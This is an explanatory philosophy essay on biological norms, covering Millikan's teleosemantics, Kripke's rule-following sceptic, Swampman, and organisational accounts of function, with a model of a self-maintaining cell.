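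Millikan argues that selection history picks out the hoverfly rule because it includes an explanation of past successes, not just a list of them. Ancestral males caught females because they turned correctly for the angle and speed of the image. Adding an exception for speeds between 500 and 510 does not help explain any of the catches. Similarly, a red coat with a fur lining keeps its wearer warm because of the lining, not the combination of lining and color.

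She says the same about a rule that fits the flies' dispositions. Suppose every male has a blind spot for images moving at between 500 and 510 degrees per second, and does nothing in response to them. The quoverfly rule would then describe exactly what males are disposed to do. But doing nothing at those speeds never helped males reproduce, so it is not one of their purposes. Likewise, males very reliably dart after anything that looks about the size of a female, but only the chases that ended with a female explain why males still chase.

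A male can have more than one rule at a time. He follows the rule about turning as a means of following a simpler rule, "If you see a female, catch her." If the female is flying unusually fast, he may make exactly the turn that the turning rule requires and still miss her.

### An answer to Kripke's sceptic

The quoverfly gets its name from a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein and published in 1982. A woman has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. She now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the same answers as plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 right and 5 wrong.

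Her past sums fit both rules. If she gave herself instructions, she could interpret them in more than one way, and further instructions would raise the same problem, much as in the regress Sellars began with. Her dispositions don't settle which rule she meant either, because people are disposed to make mistakes with long columns of figures, and some numbers are too large for anyone to take in. Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact determines what she means.

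Millikan accepts all these points but thinks the sceptic has overlooked a possibility. On her view, to mean plus is to have the purpose of following the rule for addition, and a wrong answer is a failure to achieve that purpose. People represent some of their purposes to themselves, but a representation can be used rightly or wrongly, so having a represented purpose depends on having a further purpose. To avoid a regress, the most basic purposes must be unrepresented. The hoverfly has a purpose of this kind. The purpose covers turns that no fly has ever made, so it can't consist in past behaviour, and a fly can be disposed to violate it, so it isn't just a disposition either.

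On Millikan's account, the woman acquires the purpose of adding through human mechanisms for forming concepts together with her arithmetic lessons, just as the rat acquires the purpose of avoiding soap through its own mechanism together with its illness. Millikan leaves it to psychologists to identify the human mechanisms. She therefore describes the kind of fact that the sceptic said could not exist, but does not identify the particular fact that makes the woman's "plus" mean plus.

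Her answer also requires the exception in the quoverfly rule to be a real complication, not just one that seems so to us. She openly assumes that some properties are natural and others are artificial combinations, like Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. A sceptic who rejects this distinction will not accept her answer. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, considers the assumption legitimate because many other philosophical questions require a similar distinction. That seems right, since we could hardly distinguish a law of nature from a coincidence without it.

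A male hoverfly did not choose the rule for turning and cannot revise it, but he can break it. If a nerve misfires and he turns 90 degrees when he should have turned 130, he has gone wrong by a standard that no biologist set. A blind male cannot follow the rule at all, and by the same standard there is something wrong with him. But if a gust of wind spins a male through exactly 130 degrees, he has not followed the rule, because the turn did not come about as his ancestors' successful turns did. The rule is the fly's own in its source, but he has not endorsed it, which leaves open whether it has any authority over him.

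### What a frog's eye tells it

Millikan also uses functions to explain how a representation can be wrong. On Fred Dretske's earlier theory, a signal carries information about whatever it varies with by law. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains the problem that Millikan and others saw in this, which is that a signal that occurs only when a certain thing is present can never misrepresent that thing as present. Teleosemantics avoids the problem by basing representation on functions, since a thing can have a function that it fails to perform.

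Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in their *Introduction* to a book of essays on Millikan, give the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, making other beavers take cover. This behaviour survived because it helped beavers escape danger, which it could do only when the slap coincided with danger. So the slap represents danger, and a slap at a floating log is a false alarm. Beavers also need oxygen to flee, but the slap does not represent oxygen, because the time and place of a slap vary with the time and place of danger. The first human cries of "leopard" could have been false in the same way.

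Frogs are a harder case. A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark specks, which in the wild are usually insects. Suppose it snaps at a passing air-gun pellet. The frog's brain state is false if it represents an insect, but true if it represents a speck. Both interpretations have some basis in the frog's history, because its ancestors snapped when specks passed and got a meal when the specks were insects. Bergman associates the two interpretations with different views of what the state represents. Karen Neander favours what normally triggers the state, and Millikan has favoured what must be the case for the resulting behaviour to benefit the animal, though she has since taken a different approach. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that none of the existing solutions works and offers another.

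Paul Pietroski illustrated a problem with Millikan's usual answer by imagining a creature that responds to the light of dawn. The response is useful because there are no predators in the direction of the light. On Millikan's theory, the creature's inner state means "no predators this way", even if the creature cannot detect predators. As Ryder and colleagues report, Millikan replies that people's beliefs about the future are also about things that did not cause them. She thinks the example sounds strange partly because it attributes to the whole creature a content that belongs only to one of its parts.

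Millikan also gives a more general reply in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000), a response to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. She grants that it is often unclear what natural selection has selected for, but maintains that the unclarity is "local, not holistic". We may be unable to decide whether the frog's state is about a speck or an insect, but nothing in the frog's history suggests that it is about the moon.

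Bergman goes further and suggests that the frog's state has several contents, each of which sets a norm. A frog that snaps at a pellet meets one norm and violates another, while a frog that snaps at nothing violates both. This is a good solution to the problem about norms, since the hoverfly already has two rules. The proposal is less satisfying as a theory of content, because we expect a belief to be simply true or false, and Bergman has to loosen the connection between being correct and being true.

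A more serious form of the problem resembles Kripke's. Bergman discusses Manolo Martínez's example of a speck that moves too fast for any frog to catch. Many rules give the same result for the specks that frogs can catch but different results for this one, and since frogs never catch it, there is no success for any rule to explain. The hoverfly's blind spot raises the same difficulty. Millikan can say that the rule without an exception is simpler, but then its simplicity has to determine what the fly should do at the speeds in the blind spot, since no turn at those speeds ever led to a female.

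### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys him, and by chance turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson thought Swampman could not mean anything by his words, because he had never encountered the things they seem to be about.

Millikan had published a similar example in 1984, and she concludes more broadly that because Swampman has no ancestors, his heart is not for pumping and his eyes are not for seeing. In *On Swampkinds* (1996), she adds that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is.

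Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, defends teleosemantics but states the case against it forcefully. It seems odd to deny that Swampman can represent the wetness of the water he is standing in and the attractions of the dry bank. Whether he gets out of the water depends on how his brain works now, not on where it came from.

Millikan replies that she is offering a theory of what functions are, not an analysis of how people use the word "function". Swampman's heart looks as if it has a purpose but has none, just as fool's gold looks like gold but isn't. In the real world, nothing nearly as complex as a human body has ever appeared without a history of selection, so the appearance of purpose is a reliable sign of real purpose. Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, defends the thought experiment against this kind of reply, arguing that even an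 outlandish case can usefully illustrate how scientists reason without being an example of any kind of thing they study.

Peter Schulte objects to the comparison with chemical substances. Water behaves as it does because it is H₂O, but Swampman can do everything that Davidson could, so history does not seem to explain what either of them can do. Papineau answers that the nature of a kind is supposed to explain why the same features keep occurring together, rather than what each member can do. Sophisticated eyes have evolved separately in dozens of lineages, and animals' systems for representing the world resemble one another in many ways. Similar histories of selection explain these shared features.

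Millikan also argues that we can learn about most people by studying a few because people get their genes from a common stock. In her view, we can predict that Swampman's mouth will water at food only because Davidson's did. Without a common history, possible swamp creatures don't form a distinct group, since changing one molecule at a time could turn a swamp person into an elephant or the Eiffel Tower.

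These arguments give biologists a good reason to classify things by their history. They do not show that Swampman's heart has no standard to meet, because things of different kinds can be subject to the same standard.

Millikan's argument about normal conditions is more effective. Suppose we look for Swampman's standards in his dispositions. He is disposed to think "my wife" when he sees Davidson's wife, but perhaps also when he sees her sister in the garden, and to think "rabbit" when he sees a rabbit, but also when he sees a good mechanical one. To call some of these thoughts mistakes, we have to say which conditions are normal for him, and we cannot work that out from his present structure. For Davidson, we can look at how he acquired his concepts and at the history of the abilities he used to acquire them. This seriously challenges anyone who thinks dispositions alone can determine what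 Swampman is thinking about. It is less of a challenge to a similar claim about standards for his heart, because in any conditions he could live in, he will die if his blood stops circulating.

The problem also arises in real cases. Roloff acknowledges that a new trait has no function when it first appears, unless an existing mechanism has the function of producing it. If a mutation gives a single fish a protein that stops its blood from freezing, the protein has no function in that fish, however useful it is, though it can have one in the fish's descendants.

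The same would apply if Swampman had a daughter. She would have her heart partly because his had kept him alive, so pumping would seem to be a function of her heart although it was never a function of his. If both hearts stopped, Millikan would have to say that only the daughter's had failed, even though Swampman would die too. The starving rat had a norm that it would have done better to break, whereas Swampman needs his heart to pump even though, on Millikan's account, there is no norm that it should.

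## Whether biological norms are norms in the full sense

On Millikan's account, a starving rat can have a norm against eating the corn in front of it. Swampman has no norm that his heart should pump, although he will die if it stops. Such cases invite the objection that she has described a creature's history and called it a norm. The argument goes like this:

1. To state a norm is to say what ought to be done, or how something ought to be.
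2. To describe a history of selection is to say only what a thing's ancestors did and what followed from it.
3. No claim about what ought to be follows from facts of that kind alone.
4. So a history of selection yields no norm.

The third step is hard to resist. In *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), a debate with Julia Tanney, Papineau remarks that human knuckles have arguably evolved for hitting people, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to use them that way. Some traits of human males probably evolved because they encouraged sexual predation, and Papineau calls it a dangerous error to infer that men ought to be predatory. He defends teleosemantics, so he is not trying to discredit biological functions.

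### Authority, reasons and truth

Martin Kusch, who defends the sceptical conclusion that Kripke found in Wittgenstein, thinks that a norm in the literal sense needs an authority who introduced it and who punishes deviation from it (quoted in Pelland 2019, *Grounding Normativity in Biology*). For example, Parliament introduced the speed limit, and the police fine people who break it. Nobody introduced a standard for hearts, so Kusch suspects that talk of biological norms is only a metaphor. That would be a particular problem for Millikan, because she uses biological norms to explain what intentions are. If we can understand biological norms only by comparing them with norms that people set on purpose, we have to understand intentions first.

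Pelland replies that Kusch assumes what he needs to prove. An authority can punish the wrong person, as the half-asleep guard did in Brandom's example, so there must be norms for punishing too. Either those norms need another authority, which starts a regress, or norms can exist without an authority. Pelland adds that many rules of language never had an authority behind them. When people began typing on small phones, abbreviations such as "LOL" spread because they were quick to type, and nobody set their correct use. Yet a man who ends a letter of condolence with "LOL", thinking it means "lots of love", has made a mistake.

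The regress shows that some norms have no authority behind them, but it does not show that natural selection supplies them. Kusch's point about metaphor is weaker. People understood currents in rivers before they spoke of electric currents, but electricity does not depend on water. Similarly, we might have learned the word "norm" from laws and manners and still have found norms that nobody made.

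A state can misrepresent something only if it has a fairly definite content. Cash (2008) argues in *The Normativity Problem* that when theorists describe functions precisely enough to provide such a content, they tacitly rely on the human practice of citing people's beliefs and desires as reasons for what they do. This might happen with a frog that snaps at a pellet. The frog's history seems to leave open whether its brain state is about an insect or a speck, and "insect" may appeal to us partly because an insect would be a good reason to snap. But we can work out that a heart's pumping kept people alive, and that its thumping did not, without giving the heart reasons. Cash's claim is therefore more plausible for the exact content of a thought than for the function of an organ.

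Brandom (2001), in *Modality, Normativity, and Intentionality*, defends Millikan against the charge of circularity, although his view that the norms of thought are social might have suggested he would side with Kusch and Cash. A soldier ought to march northwest because his sergeant ordered him to, and a painting ought to hang a certain way up because the painter intended it. Neither kind of "ought" could explain how thoughts come to have standards, because orders and intentions already have contents that someone can carry out or fail to carry out. The functions of artefacts can't explain this either, since they depend on what designers intended. Brandom sees no circularity in explaining a belief's standard of truth on the model of a heart's standard of pumping, because selection involves nobody's intentions. He calls Millikan's project by far the best worked out of its kind.

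A narrower objection is that biological functions set standards, but not the standard of truth. Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, accept that functions account for the norms of an animal's dealings with the world, such as the standard a frog's strike fails to meet when it misses. But they think we can explain the strike completely without supposing that anything in the frog represents the world as being a certain way. They hold that truth and falsity require a further kind of norm, which they find in language users who, in Huw Price's phrase, "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves". Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, conclude that a creature can be directed at things without having thoughts that are true or false, and that philosophers should ask how such thoughts arose.

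Hutto and Myin think that norms of truth arose with shared cultural practices. Culture may not be enough, because a whole community can agree on something false. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, describes John Haugeland's argument that neither biological nor social rules can provide a foundation for telling the truth. The bees' dance also casts doubt on the claim that we can explain everything an animal does without representation. To explain how a dance gets other bees to the clover, we have to mention that its angle matches the direction of the clover. Hutto and Myin could accept the match and deny that it makes the dance true, but then they need to say what else a true dance would need.

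### A measure that prescribes nothing

Millikan rejects the first step of the objection. In *El padre, el hijo y la hija*, the Spanish translation of her 2005 essay on Sellars, Brandom and herself, she defends her loose use of "norm" for any measure that the facts can depart from, even an average. Such a measure need not evaluate or prescribe anything.

A behaviour's function, the effect for which selection preserved it, is also a measure of this kind. Saying that an animal has departed from it states a fact, like saying that a child is shorter than average. Nothing forbids the departure, and it sometimes turns out well. Most blackcaps that breed in central Europe fly southwest for the winter, but some inherit a heading that takes them to Britain, where they do well on food people leave in gardens. The first birds to go there departed from the heading that selection had preserved, and it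 would be odd to reproach them for it.

Millikan says the same about language. Sellars described linguistic rules as "fraught with ought". For Millikan, the norms of a language are uses that have survived because they helped speakers and hearers cooperate. Many conventions, such as driving on the left in Britain, do come with an "ought", but she thinks the "ought" is added to the convention. Decorating a house in red and green for Christmas, for example, is conventional but not required.

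### The game and the hive

Millikan wrote the essay partly to explain how she and Brandom, who both admired Sellars, had come to disagree so much. She suspected a flaw in Sellars's position. She first looked for it in how he combined two ideas from Wittgenstein, that language pictures the world and that speaking a language is like playing a game. She found no obvious flaw there, because Sellars had explained how people who follow the rules of a language would gradually build an abstract map of the world. She concluded that the flaw, if there was one, lay in his account of the rules themselves.

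Sellars often compared these rules to the rules of chess. On that comparison, they are prescriptions that adults instil by training. Millikan takes him to mean that accepting a rule consists in being disposed to make certain moves and to correct others who make different ones. But Sellars also compared learning a language to the evolution of the bees' dance, which is useful to the hive because it maps where the nectar is. On this comparison, a use of words persists because it has been worth having. Brandom developed the comparison with games, and Millikan the one with the hive.

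Millikan thinks games are a misleading model. If everybody counts a position as checkmate, it is checkmate. Brandom similarly says that the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, cannot all be wrong about what their own proper greeting is. But all of us could be wrong about whether the sun will collapse, so facts about what people are disposed to say or correct cannot settle what it is right to believe about the sun. Brandom agrees, but Millikan doubts that talk of games and scorekeeping is worth keeping once we accept this.

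Brandom and Millikan disagree about where to find norms that go beyond anyone's dispositions. Brandom looks to the practice of holding one another to account, while Millikan looks to the past successes that explain why people have the dispositions they do. Those successes need not have been social. A woman who has learned to think by learning a language will find thinking useful even if she is shipwrecked alone. Millikan remarks that a bee that dances correctly could follow its own dance to the nectar.

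The castaway can also check her own judgements. She may judge by eye that a rock pool is shallow and then measure it with a stick. If looking and measuring keep giving the same result, that is good evidence that both are responding to the pool's depth. Millikan calls this agreement with oneself, and she regards agreement with other people as a form of it. People can say the same words and still disagree, as when two children both shout "That biscuit is mine". To discover that someone agrees with her, a listener has to translate their words into information about the world, much as she does with what reaches her through her eyes. Millikan grants that nobody could have developed most human concepts alone. Concepts of the historical past, for example, depend on people who had independent access to what happened.

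The man who notched a stick every evening and corrected his count by the full moon was checking one method against another. On Millikan's view, agreement between methods is only evidence that a judgement is correct. The judgement is correct if it matches the world in the way that explains why such judgements have been useful. Millikan can therefore accept a point that Brandom could object with, that two methods can agree and both be wrong, as two clocks can if one was set by the other.

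### Failing and being unusual

If even an average is a norm, Millikan's case for biological norms may seem too easy to make. Pelland contrasts an oddly shaped rock with a heart that beats erratically. The rock is unlike most rocks, but there is no shape it should have had, whereas we look for a cure for the heart. Averages also shift with what is common. If a famine stunted a whole generation, a well-fed child would depart from the average by being healthy.

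The explanatory role of selection fills much of this gap. A woman's heart exists partly because earlier hearts pumped, whereas the average height of women did not cause any woman's height. When her heart stops, it differs from other hearts, but it also no longer does what explains why there are hearts. It would still be failing to do this even if most hearts had stopped.

Brandom discusses Fred Dretske's example of certain bacteria in the northern hemisphere that contain tiny magnets and swim towards magnetic north. This takes them downwards, away from water with more oxygen, which is toxic to them. A bar magnet can lead them up into the toxic water. Dretske thought that the mechanism was still working perfectly, since it was following the magnetic field as it always had. Millikan holds that the mechanism exists because following the field brought earlier bacteria to water with less oxygen.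 So the bacteria under the magnet have nothing wrong with them, but they have failed to reach the water that the mechanism exists to bring them to. If every such bacterium had a magnet over it, swimming into toxic water would be statistically normal but still a failure.

Selection gives us no reason to care about a failure of function, as tumours show. Tumour cells multiply and vary, and those that escape the patient's immune system leave the most copies. By Millikan's definition, whatever hides these cells acquires the function of hiding them. When the immune system detects such a cell anyway, something in the cell has failed at its function, and nobody ought to have helped it succeed. The cell has failed as plainly as a stopped heart has, but we regret only the heart's failure, because we care about the person whose heart it is.

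Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "norm". Kusch and Millikan can agree about what happened to our ancestors, about which effect of hearts explains why we have them, and about the absence of any legislator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls selected functions normative only "in some sense". In 1999 Papineau accepted the phrase "biological norms" if it meant only that natural selection had designed us to operate in a certain way, but thought Millikan was wrong to claim that her theory of content contained norms. In 2005 Millikan wrote that the norms she had in mind do not prescribe anything, so she and Papineau have very little left to disagree about.

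One disagreement remains however we use the word "norm". Kripke's sceptic asked what fact makes it true that a woman adding 68 and 57 *should* answer 125. Millikan can say that a woman who answers 5 fails at one of her own purposes. If a wrong answer is only a failure of this kind, Millikan has described the kind of fact that makes it wrong. But if the woman also ought not to answer 5, something else must be the source of that "ought".

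### Why anyone ought to judge truly

Papineau answers that the "ought" comes from the value people attach to truth. Being true is a descriptive property of a belief, just as being fast is a descriptive property of a car. Someone who wants a fast car ought to tune it well, and someone who wants true beliefs ought to use methods that reliably produce them. Sometimes the value is moral, as when it matters morally that people have true beliefs about the dangers of smoking, whatever they would like to believe. Neither kind of "ought" comes from what gives a belief its meaning.

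It follows that no norm of judgement applies where nobody has reason to value the truth. Papineau describes an elderly man who would only be upset to learn his real chance of developing cancer, so he avoids evidence that might disturb his belief that the chance is low. If he can do nothing about cancer, the belief is unlikely to affect how he acts. The belief may well be false, but Papineau does not think the man is doing anything wrong. Philosophers who build norms of judgement into the theory of meaning have to say that the man always has some reason to seek the evidence, even if other reasons outweigh it. Papineau asks where that reason comes from, if not from the man's own wishes or from morality.

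A defender of such norms might point out that the man has to avoid the evidence because he could not ignore it once he had it. Papineau accepts that people may be unable to hold a belief against evidence they already have. This may tell us something about what beliefs are. But if the man cannot ignore the evidence, that is a limit on what he can do, not a rule he ought to follow.

The view also makes sense of animals and very young children, who seem to have beliefs but cannot be trying to meet a standard for them, since they have no idea what a true belief is. Papineau thinks that adults meet such standards only some of the time. They mostly rely on quick methods that often mislead them, and take more care when it matters, as in sending people to the moon.

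Papineau's account leaves one "ought" unexplained. He had assumed that if a woman wants her car to go fast, and tuning is necessary for that, it follows that she ought to tune it. A paper by John Broome showed that this was a mistake. If a man is married, he must have a wife, but he does not have a wife necessarily, since he might have stayed single. Only the whole conditional is necessary. Likewise, the driver's "ought" applies to the whole conditional, that if she wants speed, she tunes the car. Her wanting speed does not account for that "ought". Kant traced it to what it is to will an end. Papineau says only that everyone has to explain it, whether or not they explain thought by biology. This is fair, but it moves the problem of normative force from thought to action without solving it.

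### Learning to infer well

*Teleo-Inferentialism* (Hlobil 2022) keeps norms in the theory of meaning and gives them a biological basis. Like Brandom, Hlobil holds that a word's content depends on which inferences with it are good. From "This country is a democracy" we may infer that it regularly holds elections, but not that nobody in it dominates anyone else. Like Millikan, Hlobil traces the standards for such inferences to the functions of living things. The combination helps with a weakness of teleosemantics. It is hard to see how the truth of beliefs about complex numbers could have affected anyone's survival, but it is easy to find good and bad inferences about them.

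The theory starts from the idea that some capacities come with a standard for exercising them well. A cyclist can ride well or badly, and an immune system can protect someone well or badly whatever she intends, but a bucket cannot hold ten litres skilfully or clumsily. Hlobil argues that humans have an innate capacity for learning how to infer, and that this capacity comes with such a standard. When a girl hears people talk about democracy, the standard for her inferences is the one she would have acquired if her learning had worked as it should. If she reasons badly, she has the same capacity as her teachers, but imperfectly.

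Hlobil accepts a strange consequence of this. Suppose Abby grows up on an island where a parent teaches her British spelling. By a fluke, a fault in her learning leaves her spelling every word the American way. Hlobil holds that she is bad at British spelling rather than good at American spelling. If she later moves to America and nobody there corrects her, she will eventually acquire the capacity for American spelling without changing how she spells any word.

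Hlobil uses the same reasoning to answer Kripke's sceptic. A human with a learning defect might come out of ordinary arithmetic lessons disposed to answer 5 whenever one of the numbers is 57 or more, and she would be adding badly. A Martian could have the same disposition because its learning had worked well for a Martian, and it would be following the "quus" rule correctly.

Kusch could ask what makes the human's learning defective and the Martian's sound. Hlobil regards capacities, together with their standards, as parts of nature in their own right, and does not try to derive good functioning from facts we can state without evaluating anything. This rejects the assumption that to describe a living thing is only to say what happens in it. The theory is also neutral about where functions come from, which might be selection, what a part contributes to a larger system, or what keeps an organism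 going. This neutrality is convenient for a theory of meaning, but it postpones the question about normative force. If selection alone makes the human's learning defective, the original objection applies again, and if something else does, Hlobil has not said what it is.

### Explaining animals and explaining reasons

O'Shea divides Sellars's project of reconciling norms with science into two tasks. The first is to fit a scientific account of how animals represent their surroundings into an account of human thought that relies on norms. The second is to explain scientifically the space of reasons, in which people justify what they say. Millikan embraces the first task, while Brandom resists it. On the second, Brandom holds that no description of dispositions can replace talk of norms, while Millikan tries to extend her account of biological functions to human concepts. O'Shea doubts Brandom's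 reasons for resisting the first task and Millikan's reasons for resisting the view that norms are irreducible.

O'Shea also suspects that Millikan confused the normative and natural levels of Sellars's account when she thought she had found a flaw in it. On O'Shea's reading, dispositions to correct people were part of Sellars's explanation of how people come to live by norms, but he never meant to identify norms with those dispositions. To say which judgements are correct, he would have reasoned with other people about the evidence, as anyone does.

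The objection from normative force matters little for the first task. An account of bees has to distinguish dances that do what dances are for from dances that don't, but it doesn't require the bee to be under an obligation. The second task does involve obligations, and here O'Shea takes up Huw Price's suggestion that it might be possible to say in purely scientific terms what people must do to count as using the word "ought", even though no scientific term means the same as "ought". Just as Millikan's anthropologist could describe how Germans use "rot" without telling anyone to use it, a linguist could record when villagers say "You ought not to have done that" without reproaching anyone. Brandom says that such an account would be important, but he doesn't say that it can succeed.

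Pelland hopes to connect the two levels through psychology. Animals and infants have an innate "approximate number system", which registers roughly how many things are present and becomes less precise as the number grows. Infants also have a system that can track up to four objects. Pelland suggests that children build counting and addition on these systems, which would supply some of the mechanisms that Millikan left to psychologists. Infants look longer when researchers stage an impossible event, and Pelland takes them to have the same sense of "ought" as an adult who hears that 57 and 68 make 5. The proposal about arithmetic is plausible, but the infant's surprise is a poor model for an obligation because it is more like the astonishment we would feel if a dropped pen hung in the air.

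An obligation also always belongs to somebody, and it is not clear that a standard fixed by selection belongs to any individual. González de Prado Salas, in *Whose purposes?*, argues that the purposes identified by evolutionary theories belong to lineages, not to particular organisms or their traits. Selection explains why there are hoverflies that turn as they do by what happened to a long line of flies. If this is right, a male that turns the wrong way has departed from a standard that belongs to that line and not to him, even though nobody gave him the standard.

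## Norms from self-maintenance

If the purposes that selection fixes belong to a lineage, an individual organism must get any norm of its own from elsewhere. On the organisational account, the norm comes from what the organism must do now to keep existing. A cell lasts only as long as it keeps taking in food, rebuilding its membrane and replacing its proteins. Whatever stops it from doing this is bad for it, regardless of what its ancestors did.

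This is a reply to the Kantian argument that a watch fails at nothing when it stops. A stopped watch is still a watch, and its owner can wind it again later, but a cell that stops working soon falls apart. Christensen and Bickhard, in *Function as Design versus Function as Usefulness*, draw a similar contrast between a cell and a rock. Once a rock has formed from cooling magma, nothing has to work to hold it together, and splitting it makes two smaller rocks. A cell has to work to hold itself together, and it dies if we cut it in two. Christensen and Bickhard call a system autonomous if it helps create the conditions for its own existence in this way. They do not mean autonomy in Kant's sense, since a cell gives itself no laws.

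The parts of such a system depend on one another. The heart sends blood to the muscles that move the ribs, and those muscles draw in the oxygen the heart needs. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, uses this dependence to define functions. Roughly, a part's function is to work in the way the other parts need for the whole to keep maintaining itself. The heart's function is therefore to pump blood, not to make a beating sound, because no other organ depends on the sound.

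### The complaint against selected functions

Christensen and Bickhard object that Millikan's account makes functions epiphenomenal, meaning they have no effects. Swampman's heart could match Davidson's molecule for molecule, yet for Millikan only Davidson's would have a function. Having the function therefore makes no difference to what a heart does or to what happens when it stops.

Millikan could reply that many facts about a thing's past make no difference to how it behaves now. A perfect forgery behaves exactly like a real banknote, even though it didn't come from the mint. The complaint counts against her view only if a function is supposed to explain what is going wrong in a body now.

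Christensen and Bickhard think that an account of malfunction should show how much a failure matters to the animal. Heart failure kills an animal, while a mildly short-sighted monkey may find less fruit, or may get by with its hearing and the help of its companions. Both animals have an organ that cannot do what selection preserved it for, but we cannot judge from Millikan's definition which is worse off. To find out, we have to ask what else in the animal depends on the failing part.

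They also argue that Millikan's account depends on an earlier kind of norm. Selection favours a new trait only if the trait is already useful, and being useful is a way of being good for something. The first fish with a protein that stopped its blood from freezing, for example, seemed to benefit before any selection for the protein had occurred. Millikan could avoid the word "useful" by saying that the trait led to more offspring, but the organisational account can explain why the fish seemed to benefit.

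Selection is also hard to use for identifying the functions of parts that do several jobs. Walking makes the calf muscles squeeze blood up the legs, so when a passenger sits still through a long flight, blood can pool in her legs and clot. Her circulation clearly depends on these muscles, but it is hard to know whether selection ever favoured them for moving blood.

### A model of a cell in search of food

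Barandiaran and Egbert built a mathematical model to make the idea of being bad for a cell precise. The model has two quantities. *A* is the concentration of all the chemicals in the cell's metabolism taken together, and *F* is the concentration of food. The metabolic chemicals turn food into more of themselves, but they also decay. With the reaction rates that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, the equation simplifies to:

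rate of change of *A* = *F* × *A*² ÷ 2 − 0.075 × *A*³ − *A*

The first term is production from food, the second is the reverse reaction, and the third is decay. If *F* stays at 1.4, *A* settles at about 7.57, where production balances loss, in any cell that starts with *A* above about 1.76. In cells that start lower, *A* falls to zero. If *F* stays below about 1.09, every cell dies, however much *A* it starts with.

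A cell is in the *viable* region if it will survive at the current food level. It is in the *precarious* region if it is still alive but will die unless the food increases. For example, with *A* at 1.5 and *F* at 1.4, the cell loses *A* faster than it makes it, but the cell would start to recover if *F* jumped to 1.6. In the *terminal* region, which is lower still, food cannot enter the cell fast enough to save it.

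In many earlier models, the programmer decided which levels of food or water an animal could survive. In this one, the boundary at 1.76 follows from the reactions that keep the cell going. The modellers chose the rates of those reactions, but in a real cell the rates depend on its chemistry.

Barandiaran and Egbert work out, for every precarious state, the slowest steady rise in food that would make the cell viable again in time. They call the set of these required changes the *normative field*. A cell with plenty of *A* in reserve needs only a slow rise, while one that is low on both *A* and *F* needs a fast one. A cell follows the norm when its behaviour changes its situation in the required direction. It can therefore follow the norm and still die because it moves too slowly or there isn't enough food within reach.

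Barandiaran and Egbert then gave the cell a way to move. Like the bacterium *E. coli*, it swims straight ahead while food seems to be increasing, and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Its sensing includes random error, so it sometimes turns the wrong way. They show three typical runs of 500 steps, starting at different distances from the richest food. One cell drifted slightly away from the food, turned back when its *A* was around 2, and died on the way. The other two survived, though one of them started in the precarious region and went the wrong way twice.

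In a simpler version, the cell always swims directly towards the food. This cell survives from a wider range of starting points than a cell that cannot move, including some in the precarious region. These results show that the definitions are consistent and that we can measure how well a cell follows its norm. They are not evidence that a real cell has norms, because the definitions stipulate what counts as a norm.

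Barandiaran later extended the definitions to organs. A weak heart that pumps too slowly changes the body's condition in the right direction, but not fast enough. A pancreas that releases insulin when blood sugar is already low makes the body's condition worse, and a stopped heart contributes nothing.

The model also weakens the complaint that selected functions have no effects, because Barandiaran and Egbert write that norms have no causal effect either. Nothing in the cell contains the number 1.76, and the norm consists in what would happen to the cell under various conditions. The organisational account still has a narrower advantage. Its norms depend only on present facts, so two identical cells in identical surroundings cannot differ in what is good for them.

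The model cell responds to the food around it and not to its own level of *A*, so Barandiaran and Egbert say that it may follow its norm blindly. If it had a sensor for a chemical it could not digest, it would swim towards that chemical just as readily while it starved. They suggest making the cell's movements depend on *A* as well, and report that many species of bacteria adjust their swimming to their metabolism.

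### The candle flame and the bacterium

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax, which climbs the wick and turns to vapour, and the burning vapour gives off more heat. The flame goes out if it has too little wax or air. We could therefore draw viable and precarious regions for a flame, but few people would say that a flame has failed at anything when it goes out.

When conditions get worse, the bacterium tumbles and swims in another direction, whereas the flame only shrinks as its wax runs out. Bickhard calls a system like the bacterium "recursively self-maintaining" because it also maintains its ability to maintain itself as conditions change.

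Garson, who reviewed a book by Mark Okrent that defends a similar view, replies that a flame also adjusts. If we blow on it gently, it changes shape and keeps burning. Garson thinks it is almost impossible to define adjustment so that it includes a toad turning to strike at a worm but excludes a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. But the flame's bending is not much like the bacterium's tumbling, because our breath pushes the flame over, whereas the bacterium turns using its own energy and machinery that its metabolism built.

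Supporters of the account have tried to turn this difference into a definition. Christensen, in a collection introduced by Moss and Nicholson's *On nature and normativity* (2012), requires an autonomous system to have lasting structures that help it maintain itself. A cell's membrane is such a structure, and a tornado has nothing comparable. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, require a system to have differentiated parts that depend on one another in a closed loop. An enzyme is such a part, because it speeds up a reaction without being used up and the cell makes it with the help of other enzymes. A candle's wick is not, because although it guides the wax, the flame did not make it.

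But the flame did make the hollow at the top of the candle, and that hollow holds the melted wax that feeds the wick. Whether a flame has a structure of the required kind seems to depend partly on how closely we look. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, acknowledge that it is controversial whether such simple systems determine themselves. It may be best to accept that self-maintenance comes in degrees, and that a flame has too little of it for talk of norms to be informative.

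### Spawning, smoking and having no past

A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims upriver, lays her eggs and dies. If the only standard is her own survival, she would have done better to stay at sea, and laying eggs has no function. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, answer that a self-maintaining organisation can include both parent and offspring. Laying eggs then has a function in the same way that breathing does, because it helps maintain that larger system.

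This solution makes the organisational account less attractive, because its appeal was that its standards belonged to the individual. The salmon's eggs now meet a standard that belongs to a line of salmon.

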